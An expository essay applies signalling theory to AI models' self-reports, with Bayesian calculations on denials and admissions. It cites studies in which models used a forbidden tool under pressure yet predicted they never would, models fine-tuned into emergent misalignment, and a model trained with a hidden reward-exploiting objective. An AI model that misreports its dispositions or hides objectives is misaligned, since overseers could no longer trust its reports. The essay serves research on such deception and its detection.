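# Signalling by senders with imperfect knowledge of their own type

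## What a sender has, what it knows of itself, and what it says

In signalling, a sender gives information about itself to a receiver, who has to act on it. A job applicant signals to an employer, and a firm that offers a warranty signals to its customers. Economists have studied signalling since the early 1970s, mostly by asking when a sender has reason to be truthful. Their models nearly always assume that the sender knows the truth about itself. But people often misjudge their own abilities, and AI models may also misjudge how they would behave. This matters because developers may want to ask a model about its behaviour in situations that are hard to test.

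In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) put a question of this kind to nine language models, three of them in two settings each. The question concerned *PropensityBench*, a test built by Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025). In the test, a model works as an agent with two tools, and its instructions say that either would finish the task. One tool is safe and the other is forbidden, and the instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool returns an error at every call, while a series of messages puts increasing pressure on the model to finish the task, citing reasons such as a deadline or a shortage of money. The score is how often the model uses the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 79%.

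Blandfort and Pawar described the situation to each model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would use the forbidden tool. Nearly every answer was zero. Three of the twelve model settings never used the tool in the scored runs, so their answers were accurate. The other nine did use it, and their measured rates were on average 42 percentage points higher than their answers.

Such an answer can be false for two reasons. The model may have had no information about how it behaves under pressure and given an answer that sounded right for an AI assistant, or it may have had some and given the answer that would make the questioner trust it. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. The distinction matters to the receiver because better information might correct ignorance but would not prevent strategic misreporting.

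### The signalling game

The standard example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer hires from a population in which some applicants produce 1 unit of value and the rest produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Applicants can buy education, and a level $y$ costs less productive applicants $y$ and more productive applicants $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everybody else. The less productive applicants buy no education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive applicants buy exactly $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ lies between 1 and 2. Education in this example teaches nothing useful, and is informative only because it costs less productive applicants more, which makes it a costly signal.

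A sender's type is the fact about it that the receiver cares about. An applicant's type is her productivity, and the AI model's is a disposition, its rate of misuse under pressure. Private information is what the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. The receiver starts with a belief about how common each type is and, on seeing a signal, shifts weight towards the types more likely to have sent it, which is called Bayesian updating. An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody gains by changing behaviour while the others keep to theirs. The education example is a separating equilibrium, in which each type acts differently, so the employer can infer productivity from education. In a pooling equilibrium all applicants make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from it and pays everyone a wage equal to average productivity.

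Talk is different because it costs every type nothing. Sobel (2007) shows in *Signaling Games* that such "cheap talk" always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words have no connection with its type and the receiver rightly ignores them. He also shows that words can carry information only if different types want different things from the receiver. In the job market, every type of worker wants the higher wage, so all would claim to be worth 2. An AI model's denial is likewise uninformative if every model, whatever its disposition, does best when people trust it.

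### From type to action

In Sobel's version of the game the sender learns its type and then chooses a signal. With imperfect self-knowledge there is one more step, and the full chain runs from true type $t$ to private evidence $e$ (whatever the sender has observed about itself), then to a message $m$, then to the receiver's action. The receiver sees only the message. How often a given type sends a given message depends on both of the hidden links:

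$$P(m \mid t) = \sum_e P(e \mid t)\, P(m \mid e)$$

The first factor is self-knowledge, meaning how closely the evidence tracks the type. The second is candour, meaning what the sender says given its evidence. Suppose that models with a harmful disposition deny it 80% of the time. Their evidence may miss the disposition in 80% of cases, with the models reporting that evidence faithfully. Or their evidence may be perfect, and they lie about it 80% of the time. Both explanations give the same $P(m \mid t)$, so we cannot tell them apart by counting denials, however many we count.

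A sender makes an honest error when its report is false because it accurately reflects misleading evidence. If the sender departs from its evidence to influence the receiver, the report is a strategic misreport, even if it happens to be true. For example, a model may have evidence that wrongly suggests it misuses tools. If it denies misusing them in order to win trust, the denial is true, but the model is still trying to mislead the receiver.

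Blandfort and Pawar use a longer version of the chain, with eight places where a self-prediction can go wrong. These include how the model interprets the question, and how the situation, chance and the scoring turn a disposition into a measured rate. For example, if a model took "situations like this" to mean milder situations than those in the test, its answer would look false even if it was neither ignorant of itself nor dishonest.

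### Ways of not knowing oneself

Noisy evidence is right on average but contains random error. For example, a student who judges her ability from three exam results has noisy evidence, which more exams would improve.

Coarse evidence can be accurate and still combine cases that the receiver wants to tell apart. Sehwag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini had a misuse score of 15.8% when the forbidden tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when the same tool, with the same warnings, had a harmless one. If a model's only evidence about itself were its average over both cases, it could report that average truthfully, but the report would not help someone who is about to deploy it among harmlessly named tools.

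A sender may also have no evidence of its own type. Then its honest answer cannot vary with its type, and it can at best report what it knows about senders in general. Blandfort and Pawar think that most of their models' statements about themselves are of this kind. If they are right, the uniform denials need not be strategic. Senders who all lack evidence will give the same answer, which looks just like pooling to the receiver.

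The remaining case is a confident but biased belief. In *Labor Market Signaling and Self-Confidence*, Santos-Pinto (2011) adds people with such beliefs to Spence's market. Some low-ability workers are sure that they will find education easy, and some high-ability workers are sure that they won't. He draws on experiments by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning, in which students in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour tended to place themselves above the 60th percentile. These senders have no doubt to report, whereas a sender with noisy, coarse or missing evidence can notice that it is unsure and say so if the question leaves room.

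All of this is separate from noise in the channel, which enters after the sender has decided what to convey. Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, give the example of a student who has a bad day in an exam. She may know her ability exactly and still get a grade that misrepresents it. Or the grade may be accurate, but the employer can't tell whether her courses were hard. Repetition helps to tell channel noise from poor self-knowledge. If the noise is in the channel, asking again gives scattered answers whose average approaches what the sender meant, whereas a sender with misleading evidence repeats the same mistake. Blandfort and Pawar split their models' repeated answers into halves, and the halves agreed with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation in the answers doesn't account for the failure.

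### Treating the belief as the type

The standard way to avoid the extra link is to treat the sender's belief about itself as its type. The usual definition allows this. Sobel's glossary defines a type as a variable that summarises private information, and if a worker doesn't know her ability, her private information is her belief about it. The two meanings of "type", what the sender has and what it believes it has, coincide only when the sender knows itself.

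Often the substitution is harmless. Take a market with equal numbers of workers worth 1 and 2, where each worker has only a private aptitude test to go on and the test is right 80% of the time. Workers with a good result have an expected productivity of 1.8, those with a bad result 1.2. An employer who cares only about expected productivity can treat these as the two types and pay accordingly. The same goes for a receiver who wants its action $a$ to be close to the true type and loses the square of the gap. Writing $\mu$ for the sender's expected type given its evidence,

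$$E[(a-t)^2 \mid e] = (a-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t \mid e)$$

and the variance term doesn't depend on $a$, so only $\mu$ matters for the choice. The price of the substitution is that a separating equilibrium now reveals what senders believe, and their true types only as far as the beliefs are any good. The worse the evidence, the closer together the believed types lie, until with no evidence they merge and there is nothing left to signal.

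This works in a one-shot game where only the expected type matters and beliefs are right on average. It fails in four situations, and most real cases involve at least one of them.

One exception is a signalling cost that depends on the true type. Extending Spence's costs to $y/t$ matches his figures for both groups. A worker with a good aptitude result faces a cost of $y/2$ with probability 0.8 and $y$ with probability 0.2, so she expects to pay $0.6y$. A worker of type 1.8 would pay about $0.56y$. If the employer asks for 1.05 units of education, the simplified model predicts that she buys it, because it would cost 0.58 and the wage gap is 0.6. In fact she doesn't, because she expects it to cost 0.63. The difference in cost is small here, but it means that her expected type alone no longer determines what she does.

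When a sender's true type is later tested, her expected type may not be enough to predict whether she separates from other senders, even if signalling costs nothing. In Squintani's (1999) *On-the-Job Signalling and Self-Confidence*, workers choose how hard a test to take, and their true ability determines whether they pass. Suppose a confident worker thinks her ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 11, and takes a test set at 10. If she fails, she and the firm conclude that her ability is between 9 and 10, and she gets 9.5. A worker who expects to be worth 9 would copy her, since even failure pays 9.5. If the confident worker's range is instead 6 to 14, failing the same test pays 8, and copying loses its appeal. Her expected ability is 10 in both cases, so whether the two workers separate depends on how unsure she is.

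Learning changes a worker's belief about her ability without changing the ability itself. A worker who starts with the range 6 to 14 expects to be worth 10. After taking the same test once, she expects to be worth 8 or 12, depending on the result. In Sobel's game, chance fixes the type before anyone acts, so a belief that changes during the game cannot be the type. A receiver who has worked out the sender's initial belief still needs to keep track of what the sender has learned since.

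Bias does the most damage, because the receiver can no longer assume that the sender's belief is right even on average. Suppose the worker's range of 6 to 14 is a mistake and workers like her really fall between 8 and 10. She fails the test at 10, concludes that she is somewhere between 6 and 10, and accepts a wage of 8, although workers like her are worth 9 on average. She was overconfident before the test but is underconfident after it, and the firm keeps the difference. Squintani also proves that overconfidence cannot make a sender better off in any given signalling equilibrium. In equilibrium, a sender of her true type cannot gain by imitating a stronger one, and her payoff from doing so is the same whether she does it "in good faith, or with fraudulent intentions".

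Workers with biased beliefs about their ability can also produce the same statistics as workers who are merely uncertain of it, even though they behave differently. Suppose Santos-Pinto's workers are in a market with productivities of 1 and 2, where half of all workers are able, a tenth are overconfident and a tenth are underconfident. If education separates those who believe they are able from those who don't, 80% of the educated are able and wages are 1.8 and 1.2, exactly as with the aptitude test. But if the employer asks for 1.1 units of education, a worker with a good but doubtful test result expects it to cost her 0.66, more than the wage gain of 0.6, and stays out. A worker who is sure she is able expects it to cost 0.55 and buys it, though it actually costs her 1.1 if she is overconfident.

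The employers in these models can discount for overconfidence because they know how common it is. Someone reading an AI model's account of itself has no such figure. From what is known of the tool-misuse answers, they do look biased. Errors in honest estimates from noisy evidence should go in both directions and roughly cancel, but these answers fell short by 0.42 on average. Even so, calling this a biased belief assumes that the AI models said what they believed.

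## How much one self-report should change the receiver's mind

Suppose a developer asks an AI model whether it would use a forbidden tool under pressure, and the model says no. The developer already believes that one model in ten would. The denial might justify lowering that 10% to 2%, or only to 8%, depending on how well the model can predict its own behaviour and how candidly it answers. Bayes' rule gives the exact figure once both are expressed as numbers.

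### The weight of a denial and of an admission

In a simple model, a sender is either harmful or safe and answers one yes-or-no question about whether it is harmful. With probability $q$, the hit rate, a harmful sender's private evidence reveals that it is harmful. With probability $f$, the false-alarm rate, a safe sender's evidence wrongly suggests the same. A sender reports what its evidence suggests with probability $h$, the honest share. Otherwise it is strategic and always denies being harmful. For now, $h$ is the same for both types.

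A harmful sender then admits its disposition only if its evidence reveals it and the sender is honest, which has probability $hq$. A safe sender makes a false admission with probability $hf$. All other senders deny. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a denial, comparing safe with harmful, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{harmful})} = \frac{1-hf}{1-hq}$$

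and for an admission, comparing harmful with safe, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{admission} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{admission} \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{hq}{hf} = \frac{q}{f}$$

The receiver multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A 10% chance of harm means odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe. If $h$ and $q$ are both 0.9 and $f$ is 0.05, a denial has a ratio of about 5, so the odds rise to about 45 to 1 and the chance of harm falls to 2.2%. The table compares this sender with two worse ones, with the same prior and $f$. The values are illustrative.

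| Sender | $h$ | $q$ | Ratio of a denial | Chance of harm after a denial | Ratio of an admission | Chance of harm after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and well informed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 18 | 67% |
| Honest but ignorant | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 7.8% | 6 | 40% |
| Well informed but dishonest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 7.6% | 18 | 67% |

Ignorance and dishonesty weaken a single denial in almost the same way, because its weight depends mainly on the product $hq$, which is 0.27 for both of the worse senders. The small gap between 7.8% and 7.6% comes from false alarms, which a dishonest sender usually doesn't report. If hardly any sender admits anything, $hq$ and $hf$ are both near zero, and a denial should barely change the receiver's mind. The near-uniform zeros on the tool-misuse question come close to this case.

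An admission is different because only honest senders make one, so the share of honest senders cancels out of the receiver's calculation. More dishonesty makes admissions rarer, from about 12% of reports in the table's first row to 4% in its last, but each admission has the same weight.

The idea that accuracy and honesty multiply goes back at least to Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (third edition, 1820). A witness announces which of $n$ tickets came out of an urn. He is truthful with probability $p$ and free from error with probability $r$. The probability that the announced ticket really came out is

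$$pr + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{n-1}$$

The second term covers a witness who misreads the ticket, lies about what he thinks he saw, and names the right ticket by accident. As the number of tickets grows, this term goes to zero, leaving $pr$. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $r$, so a witness who is 90% truthful and 30% accurate should be believed exactly as much as one who is 30% truthful and 90% accurate. In Laplace's problem, a report of any ticket carries the same weight because a liar picks a wrong ticket at random. Denials and admissions differ in weight here because the strategic sender always gives the same answer.

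Philosophers and psychologists also separate sincerity from competence. *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) counts a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if she is sincere in making it and competent, meaning that what she sincerely said on the matter would be true. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children decide whom to believe. In the model, an informant's belief depends on how much he knows, and what he says depends on his belief and on whether he wants to help. In one of the modelled experiments, a sweet was hidden under one of two cups, and an informant looked under both. Four-year-olds who had heard that he was a "big liar" tended to choose the cup he did not point to. This works because the cup he points to depends on where the sweet is. A receiver cannot use the same method on a sender who denies everything, because the denial is the same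 whatever the truth is.

Ignorance and dishonesty may weaken a denial equally, but they need different remedies. If the receiver could make every sender honest, perhaps with a perfect lie detector, the chance of harm after a denial from the honest but ignorant sender in the table would fall only from 7.8% to 7.6%. Raising that sender's hit rate to 0.9 would lower it to 2.2%. For the dishonest sender, a perfect hit rate would lower the chance only to 7.3%, while more honesty would lower it much further. In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors for language models, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think that one could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but is too unaware of them to report them even if it were honest.

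### How often safe senders confess

An admission is only as strong as the false-alarm rate is low, and that rate varies a lot between AI models. Cooney and colleagues asked three models about four unwelcome traits, such as making up citations, with 40 questions on each. Nobody had trained any of the three to have these traits. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%. (The lack of such training doesn't quite prove that a model lacks the trait, so some of these confessions may have been true.)

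With a hit rate of 0.9 and a 10% prior, an admission raises the chance of harm to 33% if the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.2, and to 80% if $f$ is 0.025. After a denial, $f$ matters much less: the chance of harm is 1.4% and 1.1% respectively. A receiver can therefore interpret a denial with only a rough estimate of $f$, but needs a more precise one to interpret an admission. Small rates are hard to estimate. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would get through 40 questions without a false admission about one time in eight.

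Llama's answers also show that an admission can be worthless as evidence. Cooney and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to the original model and to a version trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For eleven of the questions, the true answer was yes for the trained version and no for the original. The trained version said yes to three of them and the original to four. Both said that they had a "hidden objective" and denied having a "secret objective". On these answers, an admission is no evidence of the objective, though eleven questions are too few for a good estimate.

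### Reports that a blood test can check

Surveys of HIV status are a human case in which most of these quantities can be measured. *Evaluation of accuracy and performance of self-reported HIV and antiretroviral therapy status* (Jahun, Ehoche and colleagues, 2022) compared what people in a 2018 Nigerian survey said about their status with their blood test results. Of those who had the virus and reported a status, 52.7% said they were positive, while 99.9% of those without the virus said they were negative.

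Among people who reported a status, 2.6% had the virus. A denial lowered the probability of infection to 1.3%, because uninfected people were only about twice as likely as infected people to deny having the virus. An admission raised the probability to 92%, because infected people were several hundred times as likely as uninfected people to say they had it.

The blood tests also found HIV drugs in 25.1% of the people who wrongly denied being infected, so these people presumably knew their status. If they were concealing it and the rest didn't know, the hit rate is about 0.65 and the honest share about 0.82, and their product is the observed 0.527. Some of the rest may have known without being on treatment, in which case the true hit rate is higher and the honest share lower. This doesn't affect the weight of a single denial, which would be the same if everyone were honest and only 52.7% of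 infected people knew their status.

Infected people in Tanzania were more likely to know their status than those in Nigeria. *Factors associated with unawareness of HIV-positive status* (Damian, Cosmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23.1% of infected people in a 2022–2023 survey said they did not know they had the virus, and that 24.9% of those had HIV drugs in their blood. By the same calculation, about 83% of infected people knew they had the virus, and about 93% of those who knew said so. If false admissions were as rare as in Nigeria, an uninfected person would have been about four times as likely as an infected one not to report an infection, roughly double the Nigerian ratio.

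Candour also depends on where and how people are asked. In *Discordance Between Biomarker-Confirmed Antiretroviral Therapy and Self-Reported HIV Status*, Nakalega, Haines and colleagues (2026) studied people in Zambia and South Africa who had HIV drugs in their blood. Overall, 17.0% did not report being HIV-positive, with a range from 5.3% in one community to 43.1% in another. The researchers caution that some of these answers may reflect survey errors rather than concealment. Even so, a receiver should hesitate to assume that the share of honest reports in one setting will hold in another.

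### When harmful senders are less honest

The honest share may well differ between the types, because people without HIV have no infection to conceal and a safe AI model has less reason to lie about its disposition than a harmful one. If the honest share is $h_H$ among harmful senders and $h_S$ among safe ones, a denial has the ratio $(1-h_S f)/(1-h_H q)$ and an admission has the ratio $h_H q/(h_S f)$, where the honest shares no longer cancel.

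If safe senders are honest 90% of the time and harmful ones 30%, with $q$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.05 as before, a denial leaves the chance of harm at 7.8% and an admission raises it to 40%. These figures match those for the honest but ignorant sender in the table. When honesty was equal across types, a receiver could have told an ignorant sender from a dishonest one by how much an admission raised the chance of harm. If only harmful senders are dishonest, the receiver can't do this, because ignorance and dishonesty have identical effects on any single report.

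If fewer than 5% of harmful senders in this example are honest, safe senders admit to being harmful more often than harmful senders do. An admission is then evidence of safety, and a denial is very slight evidence of harm. This reversal requires harmful senders to deny being harmful almost without exception, and it could not happen if safe senders never raised false alarms.

Some harmful models reveal their misalignment when they report on themselves. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, tends to become harmful in general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rate themselves as much more misaligned than their base models do. The average self-rating was 0.04 for base models, 0.39 for models fine-tuned on code and 0.90 for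 models fine-tuned on trivia.

Harmful models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model on six kinds of bad example, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs, while those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal and security versions gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the questions, about as many as the versions that chose the misaligned description.

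An average hit rate would mislead a receiver here. If half of all harmful models were fine-tuned on financial advice and nearly always confess, and the other half were fine-tuned on legal advice and never do, a denial has an average likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of safety. But a denial would be close to proof of safety from a financial-advice model and no evidence of it from a legal-advice model. The receiver therefore needs hit rates for models with a history similar to the sender's.

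The values of $q$ and $f$ depend on the form of the question as much as on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the versions that always chose the aligned description rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model gave 0.04. The scale showed a difference that the choice between two descriptions did not.

The confessing models may not have introspected at all. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that they may simply answer as a malicious character would. Whether they introspected does not affect the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how often each type gives each answer. But it would matter to a receiver who wanted to rely on the same ratio in a new situation, where the character's answers might no longer match the model's behaviour.

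### When strategic senders admit things too

The remaining assumption is that strategic senders never admit anything. But a sender might falsely confess to a small fault to look candid, or claim an illness to get a benefit. In the Nigerian survey, 913 people who said they were positive took the test. Of these, 64 tested negative, including ten who had reported being on treatment. The survey data don't show why these 64 people said they were positive.

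A quantity from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about evidence, is useful here. It treats a witness's report as something that may be true, mistaken or fabricated, and defines a "lie factor" $\lambda$. This is the probability that the witness reports a thing that did not happen, divided by the probability that he reports it when it did. Applied to what a sender's evidence suggests, the lie factor is $1-h$ for a denial. For an admission it is zero as long as strategic senders never admit anything. Once they sometimes do, the ratio of an admission becomes

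$$\frac{q + \lambda(1-q)}{f + \lambda(1-f)}$$

Suppose strategic senders make an admission one time in ten, whatever their evidence, and the honest share is again the same for both types. In a well-informed population with an honest share of 0.9, $\lambda$ is about 0.01 and the ratio of an admission falls only from 18 to 15. With an honest share of 0.3, $\lambda$ is about 0.19 and the ratio falls to 4, so an admission raises the chance of harm to 31% instead of 67%. Invented admissions affect the ratio mainly through its denominator, so they reduce it little while $\lambda$ is well below the false-alarm rate, and a lot once $\lambda$ is above it. The rule that an admission's weight depends on self-knowledge alone therefore holds only when both types are equally honest and invented admissions are much rarer than honest false alarms.

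### Asking ten times

Error and lying come apart when the receiver asks more than once. Suppose there are ten questions about the same disposition, and an honest sender's evidence errs independently on each. A sender is either honest throughout or strategic throughout, and strategic senders again always deny. A harmful sender then gives ten denials with probability

$$h(1-q)^{10} + (1-h)$$

and a safe sender does so with the same expression, with $f$ in place of $q$. For the honest but ignorant sender, the probabilities are 0.125 if it is harmful and 0.639 if it is safe. Ten denials therefore have a ratio of about 5.1, and they lower the chance of harm to 2.1%. For the dishonest sender, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.88, the ratio is about 1.3, and the chance of harm is still 8.1%. After a single denial, the two were almost level.

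An honest harmful sender that notices its disposition only 30% of the time still has a 97% chance of admitting it at least once in ten questions, so repetition can make up for poor self-knowledge. Repetition adds little when the honest sender is already well informed, since ten denials then have a ratio of 6.4, not much higher than 5.1. It cannot make up for dishonesty, because strategic senders keep denying however many questions the receiver asks. The ratio can therefore never exceed $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the honest share. This limit is 10 when $h$ is 0.9 and 1.4 when $h$ is 0.3.

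A long run of denials can be weaker evidence of safety than a shorter one. For the honest but ignorant sender, the ratio peaks at about 5.2 after twelve questions and falls to 1.7 after fifty. By then, an honest safe sender would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm, so an unbroken run of denials mostly indicates a strategic sender, which could be of either type.

All this assumes that lying persists from question to question but errors do not. If each sender instead decided on each question whether to be honest, ten denials would give a ratio of about 15 for the ignorant sender and 20 for the dishonest one, so the ignorant sender would lose its advantage. If errors repeat, as they do when a sender has a fixed false belief about itself, ten denials from the ignorant sender give the same ratio as one, 1.3.

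For AI models, it is safer to assume that errors repeat. Blandfort and Pawar found the models' self-predictions stable but inaccurate, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between separate runs of the same questionnaire. Varying the questions may help, but the receiver has to be fairly sure that the errors are independent. If there is an even chance that the ignorant sender's errors all repeat, its ten denials have a ratio of 1.9, much closer to 1.3 than to 5.1.

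The same problem arises with several witnesses. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but all took the same poor medical course. In the paper's experiments, people rated a group of sources as less reliable after learning that the sources shared a background, as a Bayesian model predicts.

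Laplace had already shown that agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose two witnesses never make mistakes but tell the truth only 60% of the time. If both name the same ticket as the one drawn, the probability that they are right is 69% when there are two tickets and 96% when there are eleven, because two liars choosing at random from ten wrong tickets would rarely pick the same one. A yes-or-no question about a harmful disposition is like the two-ticket case, since false denials always agree. A receiver could instead ask in which of eleven situations the model would misuse the tool most often, and see whether differently worded versions of the question get the same answer. But Laplace adds that agreement is much weaker evidence if the witnesses could have heard one another, and a single model's answers all come from the same training.

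## Reading costly signals from senders unsure of their own ability

Unlike answering the questions in the previous section, sending a costly signal requires the sender to decide whether it is worthwhile, and she can judge this only from what she believes about herself. An employer who sees a degree therefore learns that the applicant expected to find studying easy. How much this reveals about her ability depends on how many people misjudge themselves, and in which direction.

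### Four groups of workers

Besides overconfident and underconfident workers, Santos-Pinto's market has able and less able workers who judge their own ability correctly. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all workers who are able, $\kappa$ the share who are less able but overconfident, and $\nu$ the share who are able but underconfident. Employers know these shares but cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to.

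In a separating equilibrium, everyone who believes she is able gets an education and everyone else does not. Some of the uneducated are then able, and some of the educated are not. Their shares within each group are

$$\alpha = \frac{\nu}{1-\lambda-\kappa+\nu} \quad\text{(able, among the uneducated)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda+\kappa-\nu} \quad\text{(less able, among the educated)}$$

In the earlier example, productivities are 1 and 2, half of all workers are able, 10% are overconfident and 10% are underconfident. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are therefore both 0.2, so wages are 1.2 and 1.8. Wages differ by 0.6 although productivities differ by 1, which Santos-Pinto calls wage compression.

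A smaller wage gap makes education less tempting, so less of it is needed to separate the groups. If $e$ units of education cost a worker of productivity $\theta$ $e/\theta$, a worker who thinks she is less able gets no education as long as $1.8 - e \le 1.2$, so the least education that separates the groups is 0.6. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) gives a minimum of 1 for the same productivities and costs when all workers know their own productivity.

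The table shows how each group fares when employers ask for the least education that works. The last two columns give the wage minus the true cost of education, first in this market and then in one where all workers know their ability.

| Group | Share | Productivity | Education | Wage | Payoff | Payoff if all knew themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and aware of it | 40% | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
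| Able but underconfident | 10% | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Less able but overconfident | 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Less able and aware of it | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In this market, 80% of able workers and 20% of less able workers get an education. The employer can use the ratio of these rates to update the odds that an applicant is able, multiplying them by 4 if the applicant has a degree and dividing them by 4 if not. If all workers knew their own ability, the employer could tell with certainty from either observation whether the applicant is able.

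### When the signal stops working

Separation requires the educated to earn at least as much as the uneducated, which means that $\alpha + \beta$ cannot exceed 1. Santos-Pinto's condition for this can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\nu}{\lambda} + \frac{\kappa}{1-\lambda} \le 1$$

The first term is the share of able workers who are underconfident, and the second is the share of less able workers who are overconfident. Each is 0.2 in the example. If each were 0.4, wages would be 1.4 and 1.6, the education needed would be 0.2, and a degree would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. At 0.5 each, both wages would be 1.5, so nobody would have a reason to get a degree. Above 0.5, a degree would be evidence of low ability. A pooling equilibrium also always exists.

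How far real populations are from this limit depends on what people are judging. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa (2020), in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, review many studies in which the least skilled overrate themselves and the most skilled underrate themselves, so both errors are common. But people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. In one study, chess players' forecasts of their tournament results were informed but somewhat too high, while poker players' forecasts were little better than guesses. So an employer who knows how common overconfidence is in one field can't assume it is equally common in another.

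The shares of overconfident and underconfident people may also differ between groups of applicants, and the same degree should then count for more from some groups than from others. Suppose that 10% of men are overconfident and none underconfident, and that 10% of women are underconfident and none overconfident. With everything else as before, an educated man is worth 1.83 on average and an educated woman 2, while an uneducated man is worth 1 and an uneducated woman 1.17. Average pay is still 1.5 for both sexes. Santos-Pinto shows that a gap in average pay can arise if education raises productivity, because more men than women get it. It is doubtful, though, that men and women differ in confidence this way. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa report that most psychological studies find no difference in how men and women rank themselves against others, although some find one in fields that people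 associate with men.

### How mistaken beliefs can make workers better off on average

In the table, the average payoff is 1.32, compared with 1.25 if all workers knew their own ability. Education does not raise productivity in this example, so workers produce 1.5 on average in either case. The payoff is higher because average spending on education is 0.18 per worker instead of 0.25.

The gain depends on underconfidence. The average payoff would fall to 1.21 if the 10% who are overconfident were the only workers with mistaken beliefs, and rise to 1.33 if the 10% who are underconfident were the only ones. Underconfident workers raise the wage of the uneducated, and the narrower wage gap makes it easier to keep less able workers from buying a degree. Overconfident workers also narrow the gap, but they buy education that is too expensive for them.

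Santos-Pinto proves that welfare rises when the overconfident share is low and the underconfident share is moderate. With these productivities and 10% of workers overconfident, his proof covers underconfident shares between 22.5% and 40%. The table shows a gain outside that range, so the effect extends further than he proved. He concludes that helping people to judge themselves better can reduce welfare. This holds only if workers who judge themselves accurately would get more education than is efficient. If education is productive and the two types differ enough, accurate workers already choose the efficient amount, and mistaken beliefs only do harm.

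### Why overconfidence doesn't pay within an equilibrium

The overconfident workers in the table end up with 1.2, more than the 1.0 they would get if everyone knew themselves. This seems to contradict Squintani's result that overconfidence cannot make a sender better off in a given equilibrium. His proof takes only a few lines. Let $s^*(\theta)$ be the signal that type $\theta$ sends in equilibrium, $f$ the receiver's response to each signal, and $u_\theta$ the payoff of a sender whose true type is $\theta$. An overconfident sender of type $\theta$ believes she is type $\theta'$ and sends $s^*(\theta')$. If the two types send the same signal, her mistake changes nothing. If they send different signals, then

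$$u_\theta\big(s^*(\theta'), f(s^*(\theta'))\big) \le u_\theta\big(s^*(\theta), f(s^*(\theta))\big)$$

since nobody gains by copying another type in equilibrium. The inequality holds whether $\theta'$ is above or below $\theta$, so underconfidence cannot pay either.

We should therefore compare the overconfident worker with an accurate worker of the same ability in the same market. A less able worker who knows her own ability also gets 1.2, so the overconfident worker gains nothing from her mistake. If employers asked for 1.1 units of education instead of 0.6, the overconfident worker would get 0.7 and the accurate one would still get 1.2.

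Squintani limits the result to a sender's expected payoff before the outcome is known. The result does not compare different equilibria or different games. He cites two search models, neither of them about signalling, in which overconfidence can help. In one, people can retake tests they failed, so the overconfident eventually reach higher positions. In the other, a little optimism keeps an impatient job seeker from giving up too early.

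Overconfidence can also help a sender when the receiver knows about it. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes*, model two workers who compete for a promotion. Their abilities come from the same distribution, and neither knows his own. One overrates himself, and everyone else knows it. Because effort and ability multiply each other in the model, he overestimates what extra effort will achieve, so he works harder than his rival. In one numerical example, he wins the promotion 53% of the time and has an expected payoff of 2.222, slightly above the 2.217 each worker would get if neither were overconfident. In a second example, where effort builds fewer skills, his payoff is slightly lower than it would be without overconfidence.

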